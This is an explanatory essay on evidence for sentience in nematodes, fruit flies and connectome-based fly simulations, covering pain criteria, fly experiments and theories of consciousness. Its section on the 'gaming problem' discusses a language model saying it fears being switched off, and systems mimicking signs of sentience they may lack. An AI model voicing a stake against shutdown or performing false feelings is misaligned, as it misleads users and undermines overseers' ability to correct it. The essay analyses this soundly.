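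Birch sorts animals by what the evidence would justify doing, and he gives no probability that nematodes are sentient. He calls an animal a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design precautions. He puts adult insects in this category and nematodes in a lower one, investigation priorities, along with snails, spiders and insect larvae. These animals do not meet the standard yet, but further research could plausibly change that, and human activities affect them in ways that might call for precautions if they met it. Birch says that if worms did meet many of his criteria, he would reclassify them rather than treat the result as proof that the criteria were absurd.

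### Results that would change minds

The bumblebee experiment suggests a stronger test for worms. Researchers could teach worms that one odour leads to good food behind a barrier and another to poor food with no barrier, then offer both odours with the food and barriers removed. If the worms' choices depended on how bad the barrier had been, how good the food had been and how hungry they now were, it would be much less likely that they were only reacting to immediate stimuli. Because researchers can stimulate and record individual worm neurons, they could also check whether a few changes in sensitivity were enough to produce the result.

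A test with morphine could address pain more directly. If injured worms preferred cues paired with morphine more strongly than uninjured worms did, and a drug with no painkilling effect did not produce the same difference, pain relief would explain the difference better than a general liking for opioids. The shock response would also look more like an emotion if shocked worms later behaved more cautiously in an unrelated situation, for example by refusing to cross a barrier they would normally cross.

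The sceptics' case would be stronger if researchers traced each of these behaviours to its own short neural pathway and found no shared state linking the shock response, the morphine preference and the food trade-offs. Feelings would then have little left to explain. The most useful evidence might come from studies of people. Brown and Birch write that it is unclear whether anyone has investigated whether people need consciousness to make trade-offs. If people could weigh a painful stimulus against a reward equally well without being aware of either, trade-offs would be weaker evidence of sentience in every animal. If they could not, the worm's behaviour at the barrier would need further study.

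## Do fruit flies feel pain or have emotions?

Birch doubts that worms meet any of his pain criteria apart from having nociceptors, the neurons that detect harmful stimuli. Adult flies meet six of the eight criteria. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the criteria to six orders of insects and found strong evidence for pain in the adults of two, the order of flies and mosquitoes and the order of cockroaches and termites.

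### The eight criteria

Birch and colleagues wrote the criteria for a British government review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They ask whether an animal:

1. has nociceptors
2. has brain regions that combine information from several senses
3. has connections between its nociceptors and those regions
4. responds differently to harm when its own signalling chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, act on its nervous system
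5. weighs avoiding harm against other needs
6. protects or tends an injury in a flexible way
7. learns about harm in ways that go beyond habituation and sensitisation
8. values painkillers more when it is injured

Each criterion an animal meets strengthens the case that it is sentient. Under Birch's framework, meeting five criteria, as crabs and lobsters did, is enough to recommend that animal welfare law treat the animal as sentient.

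Meghan Barrett, one of the review's authors, explains in the discussion of Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary* that a "high confidence" score refers to whether an insect meets a criterion, not whether it feels pain. The review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but there was very little research on most combinations of insect order and criterion, and almost none on the eighth criterion. The reviewers also pooled evidence across each order, so a result from a mosquito could count towards the score for flies.

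Barrett contrasts insects with the worm on the second criterion. Irvine argues that *C. elegans* has no brain region of the required kind. Barrett thinks the worm's complete wiring diagram is evidence that the region is really absent, whereas for most animals we could say only that none had been found. All adult insects have such regions. This makes the fly a better candidate than the worm, but it doesn't show whether a fly's behaviour involves any feeling. To judge that, we have to ask of each experiment whether an animal that felt nothing would have behaved the same way.

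### Injured flies on a warm plate

A healthy fly on a surface at 38 °C mostly stays where it is. At 42 °C, which can kill it within minutes, it jumps about three times a minute. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization in Drosophila*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies and filmed them in groups of ten on a plate heated in steps. Whoever counted the jumps did not know which flies had lost a leg.

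For two days after the amputation the flies behaved normally at 38 °C. By the fifth day they were jumping at that temperature. The effect peaked at about a week and lasted beyond 21 days, a long time for an animal that usually lives less than three months. Injured flies did not jump more than intact flies at 42 °C, and they walked at the same speed, so general restlessness doesn't explain the result. Allodynia, pain from a harmless stimulus, is common in people after nerve damage. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* describes an adapted version of the test, in which injured flies also jumped more at 38 °C.

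Khuong and colleagues traced the change to the nerve cord. Neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA normally hold back signals from the nociceptors. After the injury, many of these neurons died, and a week later GABA had fallen by about 40% in the part of the cord the team examined most closely. When the team genetically blocked the cell death, the flies did not become hypersensitive. Uninjured flies jumped at 38 °C too when the team reduced the GABA receptors on their nociceptors.

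The result of this experiment could be explained without assuming that the flies feel anything. The injury reduces inhibition, so a weaker signal is enough to trigger a jump. The team saw no loss of GABA in the brain itself. But a similar loss of inhibition occurs in rodents with nerve injuries and in people with chronic nerve pain, and those people certainly feel something. Knowing the mechanism behind the jump therefore doesn't settle whether the stronger signal also hurts.

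The brain takes part in the escape. Khuong and colleagues found that without the brain, stimulating a leg no longer set off the escape response. According to the Chittka Lab at Queen Mary University of London, hungry flies are less likely than well-fed flies to jump away from extreme heat, and this difference disappears in decapitated flies, which can still jump. These findings rule out a reflex that the nerve cord handles alone, but the brain could be sending a hunger signal that weakens the escape response, much as hunger makes a worm less sensitive to threats.

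Nobody seems to have combined the two lines of work. The 2022 review *Descending control of nociception in insects?* describes the brain's influence on lasting sensitisation in insects as unknown. As with worms, it would be more telling if injured flies valued a painkiller more than uninjured flies did. If they did, and stopped doing so when their hypersensitivity was blocked genetically, lost inhibition in the nerve cord would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

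### Shadows overhead

David Anderson, whose framework for emotion the worm researchers borrowed, has tested it on flies. For *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (Gibson et al., 2015), his group passed a dark paddle over flies in an enclosed arena to imitate a predator overhead. As the shadows accumulated, the flies ran faster and hopped more, and sometimes froze. Hungry flies scattered from a patch of food, and the more shadows there had been, the longer they stayed away after the shadows stopped.

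The team could describe this with a leaky integrator, a quantity that each shadow raises and that then drains away. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,u(t) - \frac{S}{\tau},$$

where $S$ is the fly's internal state, $u(t)$ is the rate at which shadows pass, $k$ is how much each one adds, and $\tau$ is how long the state lasts. If $n$ shadows pass in quick succession, $S$ rises to about $kn$. Suppose the fly returns to the food when $S$ has fallen to some level $\theta$. It will then stay away for

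$$t = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{kn}{\theta}\right).$$

If $\tau$ were ten seconds, doubling the number of shadows would keep the fly away for about seven seconds longer.

A fixed reflex would not behave like this, so the experiment rules out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve feeling. It doesn't rule out the next simplest, a signal that builds up with each input and then fades. The voltage of the leaky neurons in Shiu's model does this, and few people would say that such a neuron is afraid. Because such a simple mechanism can produce persistence and scaling, these features should only slightly shift one's estimate of whether flies have emotions.

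An effect that spreads to unrelated things is harder to produce with such a simple mechanism. According to IRCN's *Visual aversion to scary objects* (2023), a release from a research centre at the University of Tokyo, flies that had been threatened ran away from a visual object that calm flies ignored. This kind of result is still missing for the worm. It suggests that the threat put the fly in a state that affects how it responds to whatever it meets next. That state could still be unfelt, like the setting of an alarm system that becomes more sensitive after a break-in.

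In Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, Gibson said that the work can address the mechanisms and functions of emotional states but cannot show whether flies have feelings. Anderson defines emotions so that they can exist without conscious feeling, which lets him study them in flies. A headline saying that flies have emotions may therefore be correct in his sense without implying that flies are sentient.

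### Anxiety at the wall

Mice and flies both keep to the walls of an enclosure, and mice venture further out after a dose of the tranquilliser diazepam (Valium). Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues (2016) fed flies diazepam in *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors* and measured how far from the centre of a small chamber the flies walked over ten minutes. Diazepam reduced wall-following by 0.83 times the ordinary variation between animals, compared with an average reduction of 0.85 in 382 published rodent experiments.

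The near-identical numbers are partly luck, because another group of flies in the same study gave only 0.32. The wider pattern is more convincing. Heat, physical restraint and ten days of isolation all increased wall-following. Across nine treatments also tested in rodents, the rodent results accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the fly results. The team then tested 17 genes that a mouse study had linked to anxiety. Reducing the activity of four of them changed wall-following, while none of 17 randomly chosen genes did the same. Changes in walking speed explained only part of the effect.

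A decade later, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, repeated and extended the work in round arenas one centimetre wide. After a day alone on a vibrating shaker without food, male flies walked more and stayed closer to the wall. Both behaviours returned to normal after a day with food and females. Isolation, hunger, lost sleep, heat and electric shocks to the feet mostly had similar effects when tested separately. Switching on a group of dopamine neurons that signal reward brought flies towards the centre, and silencing those neurons sent them back to the wall.

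The replication is uneven. In Mohammad's study, reducing the protein that clears away serotonin made flies keep closer to the wall, as it does in mice. In the new study, both reducing and increasing the protein made them keep further away. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues suggest that too much and too little serotonin might have the same effect, but that explanation could fit either result, so this one gives it little support. They also report the effect of diazepam inconsistently. The main text reports less wall-following after the drug, which agrees with Mohammad, while a figure caption reports more.

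Even in rodents, the open-field test gives inconsistent results. In the published reviews of the 2026 study, one referee cited a meta-analysis in which diazepam had a significant effect in only 59% of open-field experiments on rodents. The same referee doubted that extra walking always reflects emotion, since a starved fly may be looking for food. Flies may also follow walls partly to explore the edge of their surroundings.

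Even if flies responded to drugs exactly as mice do, this could be explained without feeling. Flies and mammals inherited related receptors for GABA and serotonin, and drugs may act on these without changing any feeling, as morphine may in worms. The match does show that the similarity between a cautious fly and a cautious mouse extends beyond their behavior. How strongly this supports feeling in flies depends on how confident one is that the mouse feels anxious, and on whether the parts of the mouse's brain that produce the feeling have counterparts in the fly.

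### Giving up

An animal that cannot escape repeated shocks may stop trying, even when escape becomes possible. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and have used it as a model of depression. Earlier researchers had described a similar state in flies, and Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues thought their own flies' behavior resembled it. After ten brief foot shocks, the flies walked more and kept closer to the wall. A day later, when they had recovered, a second round of shocks again sent them to the wall but did not make them walk more.

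This result can't distinguish giving up from getting used to the shock. A proper test needs pairs of flies that receive identical shocks, where one fly can end them by moving and its partner cannot. If only the partner became inactive, tiredness and injury would be poor explanations, since both flies had been shocked equally. That result would mean the fly's nervous system has to register whether its actions make a difference. This ability is more sophisticated than a leaky integrator needs, but a program can also track whether its actions work without feeling despair when they fail.

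### The fly on the carousel

Most research on insect feelings concerns harm. In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster* (2025), Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth looked for something closer to enjoyment by giving flies access to a small spinning carousel that served no obvious purpose. According to Bug Woman London's *New Scientist Insects at Play* (2023), a blog post about the early results, each fly lived alone for a few days in an arena with food and a carousel, which was stationary in some arenas. Some flies rode the moving carousel for up to five minutes and came back several times. Huetteroth had expected them to avoid it completely.

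Researchers who study play usually count a behavior as play only if it has no immediate use for survival, is rewarding, and is done voluntarily, repeatedly and without stress. Some flies' use of the carousel seems to meet these conditions, while other flies avoided it from the start. The repeated visits make it unlikely that flies got onto the disc by accident. The arenas with a stationary carousel also help to separate the appeal of the spinning from the appeal of a new place to sit.

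But "rewarding" here need only mean that the fly returns. Triphan and colleagues propose a function that requires no pleasure. When something else moves the fly's body, the fly gets sensations that it did not cause, and these may help its brain learn to tell its own movements from outside forces. The experiment doesn't rule out that the fly's brain has an unfelt drive to collect such information, as some learning programs do.

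Later in 2025, Kenichi Iwasaki and colleagues at Harvard reported that flies learn to prefer balls that stay put to balls that move, after handling both. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the preference weakened when the researchers silenced certain neurons in the central complex. Klein and Barron cite this region in their case for insect experience, so the study is more relevant to their theory than to whether flies have fun. It shows that the region takes part in learning about objects, but whether that learning feels like anything depends on whether the theory is right.

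### The case against

In 1984 Eisemann and colleagues argued against insect pain on the grounds that insects keep using injured limbs, which is still one of the most intuitive arguments. A dog with a damaged paw limps and licks it. If pain exists to protect injured tissue, an animal that shows no sign of protecting it probably has no pain. Khuong's flies fit this description in one respect, because a week after losing part of a leg they walked as fast as intact flies.

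But for weeks the injury changed how they responded to heat. Pain might also cause different behaviour in an insect than in a mammal, because a fly with a damaged leg has five others to stand on and may starve or be eaten if it stops to rest. An insect could feel heat as painful but feel little from a broken leg. Eisemann's observation is evidence against the kind of lasting, guarded pain that mammals have after an injury, but it is weaker evidence about short-lived pain. It bears directly on the sixth criterion, whether an animal protects its injuries.

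The biologist Shelley Adamo has argued that behaviour is a poor guide to pain, because engineers can build robots that avoid damage, learn from it and weigh it against other goals, and nobody supposes that these robots hurt. This is a good objection to treating the criteria as proof, but a weaker argument that flies feel nothing. A designer put those abilities into the robot deliberately, whereas flies and mammals share ancestors and still use many of the same molecules and cell types to respond to harm. Shared ancestry makes it somewhat more likely that similar behaviour has a similar cause. The objection is stronger for a simulated fly that someone has trained to behave like a real one.

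Adamo's other argument is that neurons use a lot of energy and insects have few of them, so evolution should not have given insects feelings if a simpler mechanism would do the same job. This assumes that feelings need extra neurons on top of those that handle learning, decisions and a sense of the body's position. If feeling is instead part of how a brain does those things, a fly that does them needs no extra neurons to feel. Nobody knows which is true. The argument would be much stronger if someone identified the additional machinery in mammals and showed how many neurons it uses.

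Key and his colleagues argue that to feel a harmful stimulus, a brain must monitor and predict its own processing of that stimulus. They say this requires a particular arrangement of connections, which the fly's brain lacks. Unlike most objections, theirs is about wiring, so biologists can now check it against a complete connectome. But finding that the arrangement is missing would show that flies feel nothing only if the theory is correct, and rival theories, including Klein and Barron's, support the view that insects have experiences.

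The sceptics have good replies to each individual experiment, but their general arguments against fly sentience rest on premises about consciousness as uncertain as their opponents'. In the odds formula, each experiment should probably get a ratio a little above 1. The experiments also overlap, because lasting arousal, wall-following and shock responses may all reflect the same few chemical systems, so multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would exaggerate the total evidence.

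### Declarations, categories and laws

Few people have estimated the probability that fruit flies are conscious. Luke Muehlhauser did in a 2017 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to a commenter on Barrett and colleagues' summary, he gave one estimate of 10% and another of 25%, which was closer to his own view. Someone who started at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and thought the later evidence was twice as likely if flies are conscious as if they are not would end at 40%.

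The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, makes a weaker claim. Its signatories hold that there is at least a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, and that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect these animals would be irresponsible. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that flies are conscious could sign it. Like Andrews's assumption, the declaration concerns consciousness, not specifically sentience.

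Birch asks for a similar level of evidence before he calls an animal a sentience candidate. Adult flies qualify, but he ranks insect larvae lower. This matters for fruit fly research because many nociception experiments use larvae. Gibbons and colleagues also generally found less evidence for young insects than for adults.

The law does not reflect this evidence. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters, and according to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, its omission of insects prompted Birch, Chittka and others to review the evidence. In that review, adult flies scored higher than the crustaceans that the Act already covered. Gibbons, Crump and Chittka have recommended extending a separate 1986 British law on animal experiments, which protects octopuses, to insects. Scientists would then have to justify their insect experiments and would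 probably use fewer insects. The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods but not insects.

Under British and European rules, scientists do not need a licence to amputate the legs of several hundred flies, so for now researchers decide whether to consider the flies' welfare. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) raise this question for their own field in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*

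## Does evidence about the living animal carry over to its simulation?

A fly that has lost part of a leg will later jump from a 38 °C plate that healthy flies tolerate. That jump is worth taking seriously as a possible sign of pain, partly because flies share ancestry and chemistry with us and other mammals. A fly's brain is also made of living neurons, like ours, and nobody designed the fly to jump so that people would think it was in pain. So when an animal shows several markers of pain at once, a cause it shares with us is a plausible explanation, and that cause might include feeling.

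If a simulated fly jumped from a simulated hot plate, the jump would be weaker evidence of pain than a living fly's. The simulation has no living tissue. Researchers copied its wiring from an evolved animal, so it shares indirectly in the fly's ancestry, but its constants, learning rules and any borrowed walking program came from elsewhere. Somebody may well have built the jump into the model.

Behaviour that is evidence of sentience in an animal may not be evidence of it in a model trained to show that behaviour. Suppose that 60% of sentient animals protect their wounds and 30% of non-sentient animals do. Seeing an animal protect a wound then doubles the odds that it is sentient. Now suppose a programmer trains a model on recordings of injured flies until it protects its wounds too. The training would have produced this behaviour whether or not the model felt anything, so both probabilities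 are close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. The behaviour therefore barely changes the odds that the model is sentient, in either direction.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that lifelike movement can reveal little about the network behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring of *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly body.

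At each moment, 148 simulated sensors report the angles of the fly's legs and body and how fast they are changing. The program mixes these signals at random and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else. Activity then spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's transmitter sets its sign. A separate artificial network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.

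The team never adjusted the worm's network. They trained only the converter, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. The score was higher the more closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies.

The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. The worm's neurons showed regular cycles of activity, but this was because the stepping legs sent them cyclic signals. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. Worms wriggle and have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in its whole nervous system. Since all the learning took place in the converter, they argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

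They did not test that last claim. One of the three reviewers asked them to do so by replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled one or some simpler system. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's network might be contributing a real rhythm to the walk. The third suspected that other behaviours, such as visual navigation, would be harder to get from the worm's wiring, and asked how the team could have known the model was useless if they had used a fly's wiring instead and connected the senses correctly. The journal's editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods. The version that *eLife* published in August 2026 predates any revision, so it does not address these comments.

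Even so, the study shows that lifelike walking need not come from faithful wiring. It is weaker evidence about markers of sentience such as wound-tending, because walking isn't one, and nobody has tried to make a simulated fly tend its wounds using a worm's wiring.

Other researchers think the lesson applies to Eon's virtual fly. Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the same simulated body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, speaking for Eon, partly agreed, saying it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model".

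Using a fly's own wiring does not remove the problem if the model is then trained. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained controller that did better with the fly's wiring than with scrambled wiring. In the hardest walking test, with fast walking and sharp turns, its average angle error was 8.3 degrees. A version with shuffled connections and an ordinary artificial network also learned the task, with errors of 13.6 and 13.9 degrees. Only a completely random network failed badly, with an error of 125 degrees.

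Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory. When Shiu and colleagues tried that assumption in their untrained model, bitter taste stopped inhibiting feeding. The trained simulated fly still walks well, so good walking is not a sign that its connections have the right effects.

### The gaming problem

Birch raises a similar difficulty about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing to continue a text as a person might. That writing is full of descriptions of feelings and reflects which ones people find believable. If a model writes that it is afraid of being switched off, its training is enough to explain the sentence. Birch calls this the gaming problem. A system can reproduce the signs people use to detect sentience without having the capacity those signs normally indicate.

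Gaming in this sense does not require an intention to deceive. Birch's simplest example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when someone presses on it, so that trainee doctors can learn how much force to use. The programmers linked pressure to a facial expression, which is not sufficient for pain under any credible theory of consciousness. A visitor who knew nothing about the project might still think that people were torturing the robot.

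A crab has no information about what humans find convincing. Birch therefore thinks that when an animal shows many different markers of sentience, the best explanation is that it is sentient, or at least that sentience is a realistic possibility.

A fly controller that learns by imitation is an intermediate case between the crab and the chatbot. Nobody has trained it on human writing about pain, so it cannot learn our criteria that way. But recordings of flies can contain the behaviour that the criteria refer to. A controller trained on recordings of injured flies might jump at 38 °C for much the same reason that the robotic patient winces. Birch's warning covers this case because it applies to designers who know the criteria as well as to systems that learn them.

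Birch thinks the gaming problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains. If an emulated insect behaved in all the ways that make a real insect a sentience candidate, he would call the emulation a candidate too. But on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that the living animal is more likely to be sentient than its software copy.

Birch's view is reasonable for emulations, by which he means software that reproduces everything each neuron does. It doesn't cover today's fly models, such as Shiu's, which gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

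Untrained connectome models do have one advantage over chatbots. One remedy for gaming is to keep human writing away from a system before testing it, but Birch points out that this would destroy a language model's abilities. An untrained fly model would lose no abilities, because it never learned from human writing or from recordings of behaviour.

Modellers can still build the expected behaviour into a simulation by hand. Minnick and colleagues did this when they strengthened the connection from the giant fibre to the motor neuron for jumping. They had a good biological reason, but the simulated escape was then no longer evidence that the mapped wiring produces one.

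The choice of inputs and outputs has a similar effect. In 2014 OpenWorm put an early worm model into a Lego robot. When the robot's sonar detected a nearby object, the program activated the model's touch neurons, and its motor neurons drove electric motors. Birch reports that stimulating the robot's nose stopped it moving forward, though nobody had programmed it to do so. This is better evidence about the wiring than the sphinx's walk, because nobody trained a converter. But people chose to treat sonar as touch and decided how the motor neurons would drive the motors. Birch also says only that the behaviour superficially resembled a worm's.

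### The markers in today's fly models

The table takes six markers that researchers look for in living insects and asks where each one would come from in a fly model.

| Marker | Do current fly models have it? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Not in use. The models described here respond to taste, touch, smell and sight, but not to heat or injury. | A programmer supplies the harm. Asis stimulates 12 dopamine neurons to stand for punishment. |
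| Integrative centres | Yes. The maps include the mushroom body and the central complex. | The wiring, though modellers had to alter the smell pathway to get realistic activity in the mushroom body. |
| Modulation by painkillers | No. Shiu and colleagues leave out neuromodulation, and no model here includes a painkiller. | A programmer would have to write in the drug's effect. |
| Trade-offs | Partly. Bitter taste cancels the response to sugar, but the model has no hunger. | The wiring, plus the predicted transmitters. |
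| Wound care | No. The fly that Eon Systems built cleans dust from its antennae, but its makers describe no injuries. | The wiring helps to trigger grooming, and a separate controller moves the legs. |
| Learning from harm | Yes, in Asis's model and in a version of Minnick's. | Programmers added the learning rule. The wiring determines which connections it can change. |

The table omits two of the eight criteria for insect pain: a connection between nociceptors and integrative centres, and valuing painkillers more after an injury. Neither can show up in a model's behaviour until the model has working nociceptors, and the second also requires painkillers.

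The trade-off is the most interesting row because nobody trained the model to make it. However, sugar and bitter activate almost entirely separate groups of neurons in Shiu's model, with only two in common at the strengths the team compared. Bitter taste seems to override the response to sugar by inhibiting cells just before the motor neurons. Sceptics dismiss the worm's trade-offs because they depend on similarly short pathways. The model may be copying the fly faithfully here, but this behaviour would be weak evidence of sentience even in the fly.

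Learning from harm looks like stronger evidence, but it depends more on the designer's choices. In both Asis's model and the Doom player, a programmer decided what would count as harm.

### Tests that would restore the evidence

Leaving aside whether software can feel, a marker that a model shows for the same reason as a fly should count for about as much as it does in the fly, and it can't count for more. The tests below are ways to find out whether the reason is the same.

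One test is to scramble the wiring and see whether the marker disappears. Shiu's model passed a similar test for feeding. Trained models often do worse. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) includes a pilot study of the circuit that keeps track of which way a fly is facing. Over 40 time steps, trained networks with 70% of their connections moved held a heading as well as networks with the real wiring.

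The networks' internal activity differed, however. It formed a ring, as one would expect of a compass, in all four networks that had learned successfully with the real wiring, but in none of the 12 scrambled networks. This suggests an answer to the reviewer who asked how anyone could recognise a useless model from its own results. When a model's behaviour looks right, researchers can check whether its internal activity also has a structure that biologists have found in the animal and that nobody trained the model to have. Four networks are a small sample, and the study had already dropped two others with real wiring that failed to learn.

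The result of a scrambling test also depends on how the wiring is scrambled. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foragers for 600 generations in worlds with predators and food that could be toxic. Some had a simplified version of the fly's wiring, and others had scrambled versions. Average success over the whole run, the study's main measure, did not differ detectably, but by the end the foragers with conventionally scrambled wiring were ahead of those with the simplified fly wiring.

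Park traced this to shortcuts between the smell receptors and the descending neurons, which command the body. In the fly's wiring, 0.012% of the receptors' output goes straight to these neurons. Ordinary scrambling raised this to more than 10%, which helped on a task that rewards quick reactions to smells. When Park scrambled only the connections in between, leaving intact those from the senses and to the descending neurons, the scrambled model's lead mostly disappeared. A marker test should use this kind of scrambling as well, because otherwise it may detect only that the scrambled model has a different route from the senses to the descending neurons.

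Park's foragers also come close to a case that Birch discusses. Birch argues that if virtual insects evolved wound care or trade-offs without encountering a real insect, it would be wrong to call this mimicry, and they should count as sentience candidates. But Park built a feeding reflex and a form of learning into the foragers from the start, so neither could count as a marker that had evolved in the simulation.

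A second test is to fix all of a model's settings using one set of behaviours, then look for markers in situations not used to choose those settings. Shiu's grooming test was a small version of this. To look for markers of pain, modellers could fix all the settings using healthy flies that walk and feed, then introduce an injury. If the model began to protect the injured part, training and hand-tuning would explain this much less well than they would in an imitation-trained controller.

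The most demanding test of a model is to predict what a drug or lesion will do to living flies before anyone tries it. Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis towards water, then silenced neurons in real flies. Silencing reduced the response for five of the six neurons predicted to be necessary and made no significant difference for four of the five predicted to be unnecessary.

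The exception was a cell type called Usnea. The team suspected that it works through neuropeptides, which the model omits. When they suppressed a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells alone, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the cells. So the model can predict the effects of lesions fairly well where behaviour depends on fast synapses, but it missed a cell that probably depends on slower chemistry. Many drugs that relieve pain or anxiety in people act on chemical signalling, so a model would have to simulate that signalling accurately before its response to a painkiller meant much.

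Modellers could turn the warm-plate experiment into a test of this sort. They would start with a simulated brain and nerve cord with working nociceptors, then remove the inhibitory neurons that die after an amputation. They would need a control, such as removing the same number of neurons at random, as Minnick and colleagues did in their lesion experiment. If only the targeted removal made the model jump at 38 °C, and the model still walked normally, it would have become hypersensitive for the same reason as the fly.

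But modellers already know how that experiment turned out and could steer towards its result without meaning to. A question whose answer is still unknown would be better. For example, the two studies of wall-following in flies found conflicting effects when flies make less of the protein that clears away serotonin. A modeller could publish a prediction before another laboratory repeats the experiment. Shiu's model cannot yet be used for a serious attempt, because it treats the neurons that release serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells.

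## Can a simulation on a computer feel anything at all?

Even if a simulated fly matched living flies in every test, we still wouldn't know whether running the same process in software is enough for feeling.

In a living fly, a neuron's voltage is a difference in electric charge across its membrane, while in Shiu's model it is a number in a computer's memory that a processor reads and updates. Functionalists hold that feeling depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. On their view, it doesn't matter that the model uses numbers if those numbers affect one another as the voltages do. Their critics think the physical material, or what it does, matters too.

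Functionalists also disagree about how much a model must copy. Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a model might only need to recreate the general type of computation, a view he calls large-scale computational functionalism, or it might need to recreate every algorithm, including those inside each neuron. Shiu's model uses the same simple rule for every neuron, so it fails the strict version even if silicon can support feeling. On the large-scale version, the missing detail might not matter if the overall organisation were right.

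### Replacing a fly's neurons one by one

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for functionalism with a well-known thought experiment, which also works with a fly. Suppose a living fly feels heat as painful. A surgeon replaces one of its 139,255 brain neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the fly behaves the same. The surgeon repeats this until every neuron is a chip.

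If the fly no longer feels pain after its neurons have been replaced one by one, the pain may have vanished at a single replacement, say the 70,000th, so that one neuron made the difference between pain and no pain. Otherwise the pain must have faded gradually, and halfway through, the fly would have jumped from the hot plate as vigorously as ever while feeling much less. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the feeling would survive.

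The idea that pain fades as neurons are replaced is harder to accept for a person than for a fly. If it did fade, a person with half their neurons replaced would still insist that the pain was as bad as ever, and would be wrong about their own experience while reasoning well. A fly makes no such reports and may have no beliefs about its pain to be wrong about. The argument is therefore best made about people first and then extended to flies.

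*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (McClelland, 2024) explains why critics say the argument begs the question. If functionalism is false, the feeling disappears at some point, and the person keeps reporting it because the chips preserve whatever produces the reports. That would be very strange, but the thought experiment doesn't show that it is impossible.

It is also unclear what the chips would have to do. A chip that copied only a neuron's spikes would change the fly's behaviour, because fly neurons also release neuropeptides and respond to hormones. A chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be very like a living cell. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, among others, doubt that the brain's functions can be separated neatly from its material.

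Even if the argument works, it ends with a fly whose brain is made entirely of chips, connected as its neurons were. Shiu's model is instead a program that runs on an ordinary computer. To extend the argument to the program, functionalists need a further step, in which one processor takes over the work of all the chips. On some theories of consciousness, the brain made of chips could be conscious but the program could not.

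### Simulated storms and real calculators

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand or feel. He thought that brains produce minds through their physical powers, much as stomachs digest food, whereas a program only manipulates symbols that people interpret. In Shiu's model, for example, a neuron "reaches −45 millivolts" when a stored number reaches −45, but someone else could read the same number as a temperature.

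Functionalists reply that some simulations reproduce the thing they simulate and others don't. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, because wetness requires water, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and a game of chess on a screen is a real game of chess. Searle's comparison works only if feeling is more like wetness than like adding, and the two sides disagree about that. As for interpretation, the stored numbers affect one another whatever anyone takes them to mean. If the numbers for the sugar neurons change, the number for MN9 changes soon afterwards, and if an engineer connected the computer to a robotic proboscis, the proboscis would lift.

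Neither comparison shows whether feeling is like wetness or like adding. Answering that requires a theory of what feeling depends on. The main candidates are theories of consciousness in general, so a model could satisfy one of them without feeling anything good or bad.

### A point of view on the world

Klein and Barron have developed their idea of an integrated model of the moving body into what they call phenomenal interface theory. Their paper *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) starts with the problem a foraging bee faces. She needs several kinds of food, has to avoid predators and gets blown about by the wind. To choose an action, she has to correct what she sees for her own movement, combine information from her senses and body in a common framework, and estimate each action's value given her current needs.

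The estimate of an action's value has several parts, such as energy and safety. For a hungry fly, crossing a hot strip to reach food might be worth +3 in energy and −2 in safety, while staying put might be worth −1 in energy and 0 in safety. Klein and Barron doubt that a brain can always add such values into a single score. They argue that an animal that can choose between such options has a first-person perspective, because it represents the world from where it is and things in that world are good or bad for it.

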